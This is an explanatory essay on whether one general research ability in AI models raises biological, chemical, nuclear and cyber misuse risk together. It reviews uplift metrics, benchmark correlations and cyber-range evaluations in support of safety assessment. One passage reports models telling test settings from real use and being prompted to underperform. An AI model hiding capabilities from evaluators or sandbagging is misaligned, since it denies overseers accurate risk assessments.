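# Correlated uplift: how one general research ability in AI systems affects biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risk together

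## What does it mean for one research ability to raise risk in several domains?

Correlated uplift means that the amount of help an AI system gives would-be attackers tends to be similar across several fields of mass harm: biology, chemistry, nuclear technology and cyber operations. The leading AI systems are general-purpose. The same model answers chemistry questions, writes software and plans experiments, and a developer who improves its research skills tends to improve them in many subjects. A safety team that tests the fields one at a time might therefore underestimate the danger across all of them. It might then have to build protections in several fields at once, with too little time for any.

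Suppose a student's yeast culture does not grow. She lists what could have gone wrong (old stock, water too hot, a dirty flask), works out what each mistake would look like, then changes one thing at a time and keeps an untouched flask for comparison. A chemist with a poor yield, a reactor engineer whose detector readings don't match the calculation, and a programmer whose software crashes only on some machines all follow much the same routine, though they need different facts. Procedures also fail in harmful projects, and a person without training often gets stuck when they do, so good advice on failed procedures could matter in all four fields.

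The UK AI Security Institute has measured this skill with open-ended questions about laboratory experiments that went wrong. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers models released up to October 2025. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions, and the best models scored almost 90% higher in relative terms, or a little over 80%. The institute ran similar questions in chemistry, so it has measured the skill directly in two of the four fields. It tests cyber skills with other tasks, and nuclear technology is not on its list of test domains.

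### Ability, uplift and risk

Each of the four fields is a hazard domain. AI companies divide these domains slightly differently in their safety frameworks, the documents that set out how they will handle the most severe risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, surveyed its member companies' practices in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). It put chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats under one heading (CBRN) and cyber threats under another.

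General research ability is skill at finding and weighing evidence, forming hypotheses, planning and troubleshooting work, and analyzing results in any subject. It is a property of the AI system, and a tester can measure it without involving a human user.

Uplift belongs to a person and a system together. It is how much more a given person can achieve with the AI system than with the other tools and sources available to them, so it always needs a comparison group. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, write it as a ratio:

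U = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without AI

The people without AI can still use search engines and documentation. Vaccaro and colleagues also recommend a third condition in which the AI system works alone, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the human contributed anything or just passed along the AI's output. If people without AI cannot do the task at all, the ratio of performance with AI to performance without it has a zero denominator and is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues think that case calls for the closest scrutiny.

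The UK institute's best-known result has roughly this form, but it is an odds ratio rather than U. Non-experts who used leading models to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with a group that had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If, hypothetically, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that odds ratio would mean 54% succeeded with AI, giving a U of 2.7. If only 5% had succeeded, the same odds ratio would give a U of about 4. Anyone comparing uplift figures from different domains therefore has to check first that they are on the same scale.

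A comparison group also guards against mistaking correlation for causation. The UK institute noticed that novices who consulted the model more during laboratory work succeeded more often. The model may have helped them, or keener people may both ask more and work harder. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) states the general rule that a correlation between AI use and better performance does not show that one caused the other, and gives random assignment as the remedy.

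Measured uplift also depends on which "other tools" a model is compared with. At the time of the Frontier Model Forum's June 2025 survey, Anthropic began its assessments from a fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared a new model with whatever was currently available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. A moving baseline like Microsoft's rises in every hazard domain as free models improve, so measured uplift can fall in all of them even though attackers have lost no capability.

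The word "uplift" is used inconsistently. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes it as not well defined and therefore hard to measure. According to the trial guidelines, RAND, a research organization, counts any gain in human performance from AI access as uplift, whereas OpenAI has used the word for gains from one model version to the next. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, defines capability uplift as the ability of AI systems to do complex research tasks faster and with less human expertise. This last definition counts a better test score as uplift, so it assumes that greater ability gives an attacker real help, which is among the most disputed claims in the subject.

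Risk depends on more than uplift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. A scheme from safety engineering, which Kaplan and Garrick proposed in 1981 and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies to AI, adds a scenario, so that risk covers what can happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Uplift affects only the likelihood, which also depends on how many people want to do harm, what materials they can get and what safeguards are in their way. A U of 5 can raise a success rate from one in a thousand to five in a thousand, or from one in ten to one in two, so the same uplift can add different amounts of risk.

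Joint risk across several domains can mean expected harm, which is the sum over the domains of probability times severity. It can also mean the chance of at least one catastrophe in some period, or the chance of several. Dependence between the domains affects these measures differently, so the claim that joint risk is understated is incomplete without a named measure.

### The argument, premise by premise

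Laid out in full, the case for concern runs like this:

1. Abilities in the hazard domains share a common cause, a single condition that raises each of them directly, and that condition is general research ability. The test is whether scores in the four domains rise together across models, and why.
2. The ability produces real uplift in each domain. Here one has to ask how far it carries in each domain before something else, such as materials or hands-on skill, stops an attacker.
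3. Safety assessments treat the domains separately. How companies' frameworks combine the domains, if they do, settles this.
4. Separate treatment loses information that matters. That turns on what correlation does to the total risk, on whether safeguards and tests can fail in several domains at once, and on whether a crossed threshold in one domain warns of the others.

Conclusion: joint risk is higher than the separate assessments suggest, and safeguards come late in several domains at once.

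The conclusion makes two separate claims, one about adding up risks and one about having safeguards ready in time. A company could get either one right and the other wrong. Even with a correct total, it could be late, because safeguards have a lead time, the time it takes to build and test them before anyone can rely on them. A team that starts each safeguard only when its domain's alarm goes off will struggle if the same model sets off several alarms.

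The claim of real uplift in every domain is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights in which 527 people with little training drew up plans on paper in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear domains. Some used an unreleased model and others only internet search, and the experts who graded the plans did not know which participants had used the model. The model gave expert-quality instruction in all four domains, in 19% to 69% of cases depending on the domain, but its help met the study's standard for material uplift only in the radiological domain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own evaluation.

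That is a real problem for anyone who infers uplift directly from ability, though how serious a problem is less clear. A gain counted only if it was statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, covered at least a tenth of the scoring range, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in plans that participants revised. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such corrections can hide real risks. They want tests that can show an effect is small, because a non-significant result shows only that nobody detected one. Meeting the standard in one domain but not in another also does not establish that the two differ, especially when the participants and tasks differed as well. The study also covered only one model and had no cyber part. It shows that ability and uplift can diverge, but not how much uplift went undetected in the other domains.

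It is easier to find evidence that assessments keep the domains apart. A capability threshold is a level of ability in one domain at which a developer's framework requires stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a model that crosses one may call for more rigorous assessment of that domain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets separate priorities for cyber misuse and for biological and chemical security, although it reports that some developers can no longer rule out "high" risk in either area. It lists what the areas have in common, such as agreed risk thresholds and shared reporting of incidents, but the list doesn't include a combined estimate of risk. Older standards may be part of the reason. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points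 out that most AI risk standards date from before general-purpose systems and address systems built for narrow uses.

Testing each domain separately does not necessarily miss any risk, because evaluators can still judge the results together afterward. But a combined increase could go unnoticed if each domain's share is small. The Frontier Model Forum uses the term "risk creep" for a similar problem across a series of models, where each adds too little risk to cross any threshold but the total becomes large. The same could happen across the domains of one model if risk rises modestly in each and crosses no threshold. Whether this happens depends on the size of the increases, which can't be worked out from the argument alone.

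### Three things called correlation

The word "correlation" does a lot of work in this debate, and it refers to at least three different things.

Scores are correlated across models when the models that do better on biology tests also do better on cyber tests. The UK institute found that capabilities were improving rapidly in all the domains it tested. This fits such a pattern, but two quantities that both grow over time will look correlated even if they are unrelated.

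Assessment errors may also be correlated, so that an evaluator who underrates a model in chemistry has probably underrated it in cyber operations too. One possible cause is weak preparation. When the UK institute improved the software that supplies a model's instructions and tools, the model's score on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. An evaluator with an equally poor setup in every domain would underrate the model in all of them. The model's own behavior could also cause such errors. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats deception of evaluators as a risk factor that may apply across domains,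 unlike the misuse of a particular kind of weapon. The UK institute got models to underperform on purpose by prompting them to, but it had seen no evidence of a model doing so unprompted.

Correlated attacks are events that show positive dependence, meaning that an attack in one domain makes an attack in another more probable.

A comparison with the weather may help to distinguish these. Temperatures in two neighboring cities rise and fall together through the year. This doesn't suggest that both cities' thermometers read low, though they might if the same factory made them. Nor does it mean that fires break out in both cities on the same day. Hot days raise the risk of fire in both, but among equally hot days, a fire in one city isn't evidence of a fire in the other unless something else connects them, such as an arsonist who travels between the cities.

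A correlation between scores in different domains comes from comparing many models, but attackers use the particular models available to them. For a given model that provides a fixed amount of help, general research ability is a constant. It may make attacks more frequent in every domain, but it cannot make attacks in different domains cluster. Clustering requires some further link, such as one group attacking in two domains or a single trick getting past a model's safeguards in both.

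Uncertainty about how much a model helps attackers can also link risks across domains. If an attack succeeds in one domain and the model clearly contributed, that is evidence that the model helps more than people thought, so a sensible assessor will raise the estimates for the other domains too. This makes the assessor's probabilities positively dependent even when the attackers have no connection with one another. The effect on each measure of joint risk has to be calculated. Correlated test scores alone do not establish this dependence, which has to come from shared uncertainty or one of the other links.

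### Common cause and propagation

Harms in two domains can also be correlated through different causal structures. In one, a common cause directly changes both outcomes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives the example of a system that gets better at chemical synthesis, which may support the production of both medicines and toxic substances. An improvement in a broader skill, such as general troubleshooting, could help one person fix a failing chemical procedure and another fix failing attack software. The two people need not know each other, and stopping one would not stop the other.

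Propagation means that harm in one domain leads to harm in another. The same work warns that AI systems connected to physical laboratories bring "cyber-kinetic" vulnerabilities, meaning that an intrusion into the software can affect the equipment. If an intruder disrupted an automated laboratory and a hazardous substance escaped, the cyber incident would become a chemical or biological one, even if the intruder had no skill in chemistry or biology.

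Harms that share a common cause and harms that lead to one another could look identical in a record of incidents, since in both cases they appear together, but the two need different evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, separate the failure that starts a catastrophe from the process that spreads it, and insist that support for one step does not automatically support the whole path. Test scores in biology and cyber operations may bear on whether there is a common cause, but they are no evidence that a break-in at a laboratory would end in a release, which depends on valves, alarms and the people on shift.

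The four-premise argument relies only on a common cause. Propagation, where an incident in one domain causes an incident in another, would add to that risk and needs a different remedy. Keeping a laboratory's safety controls off the network prevents a cyber incident from causing a physical one, but it doesn't make a model that has become better at research any less useful to the next person with a failed procedure.

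## Do scores in the four domains rise together, and why?

If general research ability is a common cause of skill in all four hazard domains, AI models that do well on biology tests should also tend to do well on chemistry, cyber and nuclear tests. Researchers test this by giving many models the same benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) and comparing the scores. Scores on ordinary subjects such as math and coding are strongly correlated. There is less evidence for hazardous subjects, and hardly any for nuclear technology.

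### Extracting a general factor

Principal component analysis starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Benchmarks use different scales, so an analyst first converts every column to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most, which is called the first principal component. When every benchmark gets a positive weight of similar size, this component works much like an average score, and analysts call it a general factor. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining spread, and each later component does the same with what is left.

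The share of the variance that the first component accounts for depends on how closely the benchmarks agree. For K benchmarks that all correlate with one another at the same level r, it is

share = [1 + (K − 1) × r] ÷ K

The first principal component explains 20% of the variance in standardized scores on five unrelated benchmarks, and 76% if every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.7. Even a table of random numbers has a first component, so analysts generate random tables of the same shape and keep only the components that explain more variance than chance would produce.

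Real scores pass this test easily. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, analyzed a more varied set of benchmarks that included video questions and computer-use tasks alongside math and coding. In that analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component accounted for a smaller share, about half the variance. Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models.

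Missing scores are a constant nuisance, because few models take every test. Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets around this by giving each model a single capability number and working out what score that number should produce on each benchmark. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* sets out the formula:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is a slope that sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A computer adjusts these numbers until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

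On a made-up benchmark with a difficulty of 145 and a slope of 0.2, a model with a capability of 145 should score 50%. Models at 150, 155 and 160 should score 73%, 88% and 95%. Equal steps in capability yield smaller gains as scores near the benchmark's ceiling, which is roughly how real benchmarks behave.

The formula assumes a general factor, since it gives each model only one number. Epoch AI found that this number predicts scores very well, which is evidence for a general factor because a single number would predict scores badly if skills were unrelated.

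Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks two at a time using rank correlation, which considers only how each benchmark orders the models. Identical orders give 1 and unrelated orders give about 0. The median across all pairs was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two math tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. The methods paragraph swaps those last two figures, which must be a mistake, because Epoch AI describes the correlations as nearly as high across types as within them. The analysis also gives the number of benchmarks as 17 in one place and 15 in another. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so any individual correlation is rough.

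### The evidence from hazardous subjects

Epoch AI sorted those benchmarks into math, coding, reasoning and "other." None of these categories is a hazard domain, and according to Epoch AI the benchmarks behind the general index include almost no cybersecurity. A general factor drawn from math and coding could in principle be only weakly related to ability in chemistry or hacking.

The most direct check of whether these scores rise together is two years old. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) derived a general capability score for 26 chat models from a dozen ordinary benchmarks and compared it with their scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice tests of knowledge that could be useful for causing mass harm. The correlation with general capability was 87.5% in biology, 81.1% in chemistry and 86.0% in cybersecurity. The paper reports all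 three correlations as negative because it gives models with more dangerous knowledge lower scores on WMDP.

For comparison, the general component accounted for 70.8% of the variance in the ordinary benchmarks, so a typical one correlated with it at about 84% (the square root of 0.708). The hazard tests therefore tracked general capability about as closely as the ordinary tests did. The method doesn't always find a strong link, since Ren and colleagues got relatively low correlations for tests of social bias and of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy.

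These figures show how closely each hazard test correlates with general capability, and they also limit how weakly the hazard tests can correlate with one another. With figures of 87.5% for biology and 81.1% for chemistry on the same models, the rank correlation between the two tests must be between 0.43 and 0.99. If general capability were the only thing the tests had in common, the correlation would be the product of the two figures, about 0.71.

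The weak point is the choice of models, which ranged from one with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to some with more than a hundred times as many. A tiny model fails at nearly everything. The hazard scores also correlated just as well with training compute, the amount of calculation used to build each model: 91.1% in biology, 83.0% in chemistry and 85.7% in cybersecurity. The tests covered only knowledge, so they did not directly measure planning or troubleshooting.

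More recent results point the same way but are not conclusive. The UK AI Security Institute found that leading models had far surpassed PhD-level experts on its biology questions and were catching up quickly in chemistry. Part of that difference arises because the experts, whose scores are the baseline, got 38% on the biology questions and 48% on the chemistry ones. In cybersecurity, the institute reports that models went from completing just over 10% of apprentice-level tasks in early 2024 to 50% in 2025. Scores rose in all three subjects, but these results don't show whether a model that outperforms its rivals in one subject also does so in another.

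Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, come a little closer to an answer, because they gave 12 commercial models the same tests of hazardous knowledge. The models came from four families and were released over 41 months, and knowledge rose within every family. But the study treats chemistry and biology as one domain, and its cyber pilot included only three models, too few to show whether cyber skill rises with skill in that combined domain.

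Almost none of this evidence covers nuclear technology, and the UK institute's tests don't either. WMDP covers only biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) has safety sections on biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyber offense but none on nuclear weapons. The Amazon study by Gupta and colleagues included a nuclear part but tested only one model, so it can't show whether scores rise together across models. Governments and developers may have secret results, but publicly, the claim that all four domains rise together is based on data from three and a guess that nuclear skills behave like other scientific ones.

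### What release dates can do to a correlation

Newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and that alone can create a general factor. Suppose developers release four models a year and testers score each one on identifying birds and on bookkeeping. The two skills are unrelated, but developers improve each by 20 points a year.

| Year | Model 1 (birds, bookkeeping) | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
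|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 25, 15 | 25, 25 | 35, 15 | 35, 25 |
| 2024 | 45, 35 | 45, 45 | 55, 35 | 55, 45 |
| 2025 | 65, 55 | 65, 65 | 75, 55 | 75, 65 |

Within any one year, the correlation is exactly zero. Of the two models that are better at birds, one is good at bookkeeping and the other isn't. Across all twelve models, though, the correlation is 0.91, and the first principal component accounts for 96% of the variance. A developer that doubled its spending on birds would get no better at bookkeeping, but an analyst could easily take these figures as evidence of a general factor behind both skills.

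Epoch AI points to real benchmarks with this problem. One, which measures how long a task a model can complete, includes models from 2019 to 2025, which nearly any test would rank in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

The remedy is to compare models of similar age. If there are too few, an analyst can fit a trend line to each benchmark's scores over time and compare only the residuals, which measure how far each model scores above or below the trend for its release date. In the bird example, the residuals don't correlate.

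Scores do rise together in real data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the date trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, but all ten pairs of benchmarks still correlated positively, at 0.71 on average. Krakauer compares this with an average of 0.82 before the adjustment, but that figure seems to come from a larger set of eight benchmarks. A 90% share on five benchmarks implies an average correlation of about 0.87, so the average probably fell by more than the difference between 0.82 and 0.71.

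Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used a larger and newer sample of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks, captured in July 2026. (The same model at two effort settings counts as two configurations.) Zhu used factor analysis, which is similar to principal components analysis but excludes variance specific to a single benchmark. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the benchmarks' shared variance, and 59.6% after adjustment for date. This change is highly uncertain, with a 95% interval that runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7. When Zhu kept only one configuration of each model, the first factor's share was 90.2% before the date adjustment and 24.1 points lower after it.

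A model's size, like its age, can inflate the correlation between its scores on different tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) took scores on 19 language and reasoning tasks and subtracted what each model's parameter count would predict. The average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

So when a model was built and how big it is explain a good part of the general factor, but leave a good part unexplained. It's hard to be more exact, because no adjustment is neutral. If a single underlying ability has been improving steadily and raising every score, subtracting the date trend removes some of the effect under study. Adjusting for date also doesn't account for differences in spending. A company may release its flagship and its budget model in the same week, and the flagship will score higher on nearly everything. Zhu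 tried to deal with this by also adjusting for training compute in the 58 models with known figures. Adjusting for date and compute together lowered the first factor's share by 9.3 points, less than the 16.5 points for date alone. Zhu's explanation is that later models are also larger, so the two adjustments overlap.

Comparing only models of similar age leaves few models in each group. Krakauer found an average correlation of 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 among seven from the following six months, and 0.43 among four from September 2024 onward. Krakauer takes the decline as a sign that models began to specialize when developers started training them to reason at length. That may be right, but four models are too few to support much of a conclusion. Also, as scores approach a benchmark's maximum, the differences between models shrink until noise determines the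 ranking. In Zhu's data from 2026, every pair of benchmarks still correlated positively before any adjustment, at 0.79 on average.

None of these three studies included tests of hazardous knowledge. Someone would need to give the same biology, chemistry, cyber and nuclear tests to a group of models released within a few months of one another, and check whether the models that do well for their age in one domain also do well in the others. The study wouldn't be complicated, and developers already test their own models in several of these domains, but they often use private questions, so nobody can compare the results.

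Compute is an obvious confounder in these comparisons, but it is still partly relevant. If a larger training run raises scores in biology and cybersecurity together, the size of the run is a common cause, and a safety team would be right to expect both scores to rise. This cause is different from general research ability, though, because a larger run might only teach a model more facts about everything.

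### "Deep" and "contingent" explanations

Epoch AI describes two simplified worlds that could explain why models that are unusually good at one thing would be good at others. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated, so all a developer can do is raise that ability, which improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work. They rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

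AI has had periods that resembled each world. AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind system, played go better than any human and could do nothing else. A few years later, language models trained only to predict the next word of web text began to outperform specialized programs on one language task after another. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, so we can't tell from a high correlation which one we are in.

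In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on different mental tests correlate, and he attributed this to general intelligence. Krakauer stresses that the existence of the correlation and its cause are separate claims. A rival account from 1916 explains the correlation without any single ability: each test draws on many small skills, and the sets of skills overlap. This account fits the hazard domains fairly well, since a biology task and a cyber task may both require a model to read long documents, write code to process data and keep track of a plan over many steps. Improving those skills raises both scores, even if nothing worth calling general research ability exists.

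As of August 2026, Epoch AI still regarded the cause of the correlations as an open question. *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) includes it in its list, along with how well reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, carries over to tasks outside the training set. There are signs that it does carry over. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch AI has not disclosed, and they do nearly as well on a coding benchmark in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI also suggests that the general factor might partly reflect how long a model can reason coherently.

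Developers' spending fits the contingent world better. They buy or build large sets of practice tasks for particular industries, which would be a strange use of money if one general ability were enough for all of them. Reflection's report, for example, has separate headings for training in software engineering, terminal use, math and science, competitive coding, web search and professional work. But training on a wide range of tasks might also be the best way to build one general ability, so the spending isn't conclusive evidence.

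Even without one general ability behind them, scores in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity could rise together because of commercial demand. Software companies want models that find security flaws, and drug and chemical companies want models that help in the lab. These skills also have dangerous uses, so the scores would rise even if nobody paid for dangerous skills specifically. Nuclear engineering is a much smaller market, so its scores might lag.

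That would make nuclear tests informative for reasons beyond safety. Epoch AI proposes looking for a benchmark of something unusual that models haven't trained on, and checking whether scores on it follow the general factor. A nuclear test might come close to meeting that description, although models have surely been trained on many physics textbooks, and nobody outside the companies knows exactly what else was in the training data.

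### Signs of specialization

One clue is the variation that the general factor doesn't explain. The second component in Epoch AI's analysis, which Epoch AI called "Claudiness," gave positive weights to tasks in which a model operates a computer or takes a long series of actions, and negative weights to vision and advanced math. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other work that models do on their own, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced math as a side effect.

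This is weak evidence for the contingent world, as Epoch AI acknowledges, because the component was only just larger than chance would produce and the models are now out of date. It does suggest that a developer can push one kind of skill ahead of the others, though it doesn't show how far. Zhu tried to predict scores on four benchmarks of paid professional work and tool use from scores on other benchmarks. A single average explained 77% of the variance and three factors explained 81%, but this gain disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods. A single number still seems to capture most of the difference between models.

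Krakauer makes a stronger claim for specialization, based on the correlations between the five benchmarks after subtracting the general factor. Most were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the subtraction produces nearly that result by itself. When five benchmarks have almost equal weights, what remains after subtraction nearly cancels out for each model, and five quantities that sum to zero have an average correlation of about −0.25. The positive correlations that remained are more interesting. Hard math correlated with graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic correlated with basic coding (0.53). With only 19 models, though, these clusters may not appear in a larger sample.

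In cybersecurity, two recent models scored ahead of the trend. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a Cyber index and drew a trend line from early 2025. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to selected partners in April 2026, was about 7 months ahead of the line, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

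Epoch AI's Cyber index can't show on its own whether cyber skill has improved faster than other skills. A model that is 7 months ahead of the cyber trend might also be 7 months ahead in everything else, which is what we would expect if the deep explanation is right. To tell the difference, Epoch AI would have to compare the model's lead in cybersecurity with its lead on the general index. It can't do this for an early version of Mythos Preview, which according to Epoch AI has a Cyber index score but no general one. Epoch AI also rescales its domain indexes to climb at the same overall pace as the general index, so if two of them rise together over several years, that is a result of the scaling. The indexes can still reveal a sudden jump or a developer with a particular strength.

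The Mythos result also shows that skills within a single domain may not improve together. Most benchmarks in the Cyber index measure whether a model can exploit known software flaws, and the improvement there was clear. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the apparent progress in finding new flaws came from the model and how much from a surge in spending on the search. If these two cyber skills can improve at different rates, biology and cybersecurity probably don't always improve at the same rate either.

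Uneven performance in science could be read as further evidence against a general factor. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran three models more than 25,000 times in eight simulated research settings. The models were reliable at well-defined jobs such as setting up a molecular simulation, but did much worse when they had to form and test hypotheses, for example to identify what was dissolved in a sample. In the hardest versions of two such tasks, even the best setup scored below 60%.

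But a general factor concerns how models rank against one another, and it doesn't require every task to be equally easy. If a school sets an easy history exam and a hard physics exam, the same students can still come top in both. Ríos-García and colleagues tested three models, one of them from 2024, so they couldn't have measured a correlation between fields anyway.

More relevant here, the study also found that a model's measured reasoning ability was the best predictor of success. It accounted for 41% of the variance that the statistical model explained, while the choice of task and its scope accounted for another 30%. The models also showed the same weaknesses across tasks. They ignored evidence they had just gathered in 68% of runs overall, and in at least 60% of runs for every type of task. (Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, did the labeling, so those rates deserve some caution.)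 One would expect shared weaknesses if a model works the same way in every subject. Yet in two of the eight settings, two of the three models lacked the knowledge of the field to get far. Research ability may well be general, but it also depends on knowledge specific to each field.

### Taking hazardous knowledge out

That suggests a more direct test, which is to remove the facts and see what else is lost. A developer can filter documents on a hazardous subject out of the training data, or use unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove such knowledge. The WMDP tests were partly meant for this, and Ren and colleagues describe them as a way to judge how well such suppression works.

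Suppose a model trained on filtered data scores 25% on four-option WMDP questions, no better than guessing, and keeps all its other scores. That would rule out the strictest version of the deep world, in which nobody can lower one skill without lowering the rest. The model would also be far off the 2024 pattern, with high general capability and almost no hazardous knowledge. If enough developers filtered their data, the correlation between general and hazard scores would weaken across the industry, even if models still learned in the same way.

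The result would be less informative about general research ability. A model that never read about a subject might still know how to compare explanations for a failed experiment, and a user could paste in the missing background from a textbook. A more revealing test gives the filtered model that background and then asks it to troubleshoot. If it does as well as an unfiltered model, the filter removed facts without affecting the common cause. If it still does badly, skill in that subject is at least partly separable.

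The answer could differ by domain. A good deal of hazardous knowledge in biology is specialized, and a model can be useful to most people without it. Hazardous cybersecurity skills look harder to separate from ordinary programming. A model that can read a large program, trace a fault and write code to reproduce it already has many of the skills an attacker wants, and no developer is going to filter out programming. A developer that filtered hazardous biology out of its training data might therefore produce a model that is weak in that domain but as strong as ever in cybersecurity.

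### If a developer trains hard in one domain

The explanations lead to different forecasts of what happens when a developer puts much more training into one domain, such as cybersecurity. The forecast from psychology's overlap account falls between those for Epoch AI's two worlds.

| | Deep: one ability | Overlap: many shared skills | Contingent: separate abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber scores | Rise, because the general ability rises | Rise | Rise |
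| Biology and chemistry scores | Rise about as much as their usual link with cyber scores implies | Rise on tasks that involve code, data or long plans, and hardly at all on factual questions | Stay put unless the developer trains for them too |
| Nuclear scores | Rise without any nuclear training | Rise on calculation and troubleshooting | Stay put |
| Correlation across models as developers specialize | Stays high | Falls somewhat | Falls a lot |

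The overlap column fits the evidence best so far, though not by a wide margin. Anthropic's models got better at coding and computer use without becoming exceptional at advanced math, which is hard to explain in a pure deep world. Models also improved on puzzles from an undisclosed game. That is hard to explain in a pure contingent world, because it's unlikely that anyone trained them on the game. The correlations that remain after adjusting for date and size are compatible with all three columns.

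A developer could learn much more from a single model. It would save a copy before the extra cyber training, train the other copy, and give both the same tests in all four domains. The two copies would share their age, size and nearly all their training data, so none of those could explain a difference in scores. Suppose that cyber scores rose by 20 points and chemistry scores by 2. A safety team could then estimate that chemistry gains a tenth as much as cyber from this training, rather than having only a correlation. The test needs some care, because companies usually train for several subjects at once, and a point on a chemistry test doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on a cyber test. The chemistry and biology tests would also have to cover both troubleshooting and facts, since a shared research ability, if it exists, should show up in troubleshooting.

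## How far does the same ability carry in each domain?

Even if the extra cyber training makes a model better at troubleshooting in every domain, an attacker still has to get materials, do the practical work and avoid getting caught. A model's advice helps with some of these tasks much more than with others, so the same gain in research ability could matter a great deal in cyber operations and hardly at all in nuclear technology.

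### A chain of stages

A simple way to compare the domains is to split an attack into stages that must all succeed. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each p is the chance of getting through one stage for somebody who has got through all the earlier ones.

We can model an attack that begins with research using two probabilities, one for completing the research and one for completing everything after it. In this example, an AI system raises the first from 0.2 to 0.6.

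| Chance of passing the remaining stages | Success without AI | Success with AI | Relative uplift | Absolute uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3 | 0.20 |
| 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 3 | 0.004 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |

The relative uplift, the ratio U, is 3 in both of the first two rows. The absolute uplift, the difference between the two chances, is fifty times larger in the first row than in the second. In the last row, the attacker can't get a material that the attack needs, so better research changes nothing and the ratio is undefined (zero divided by zero).

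A small absolute uplift can still matter if the potential harm is large enough. Adding 0.004 to the chance of an attack that would kill a million people adds 4,000 expected deaths per attempt, while adding 0.2 to the chance of one that would kill a thousand adds 200.

The example assumes AI helps at only one stage. If it helps at several, the gains multiply. A system that made someone 1.5 times as likely to pass each of four stages would make them about five times as likely to succeed.

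### Cyber operations

Almost all of a cyberattack takes place on computers, so a model can help at nearly every stage. It can also do the work itself, so that nobody has to understand or carry out its advice.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' cyber ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build with weaknesses for a model to find. One range, "The Last Ones," is a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full control, that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

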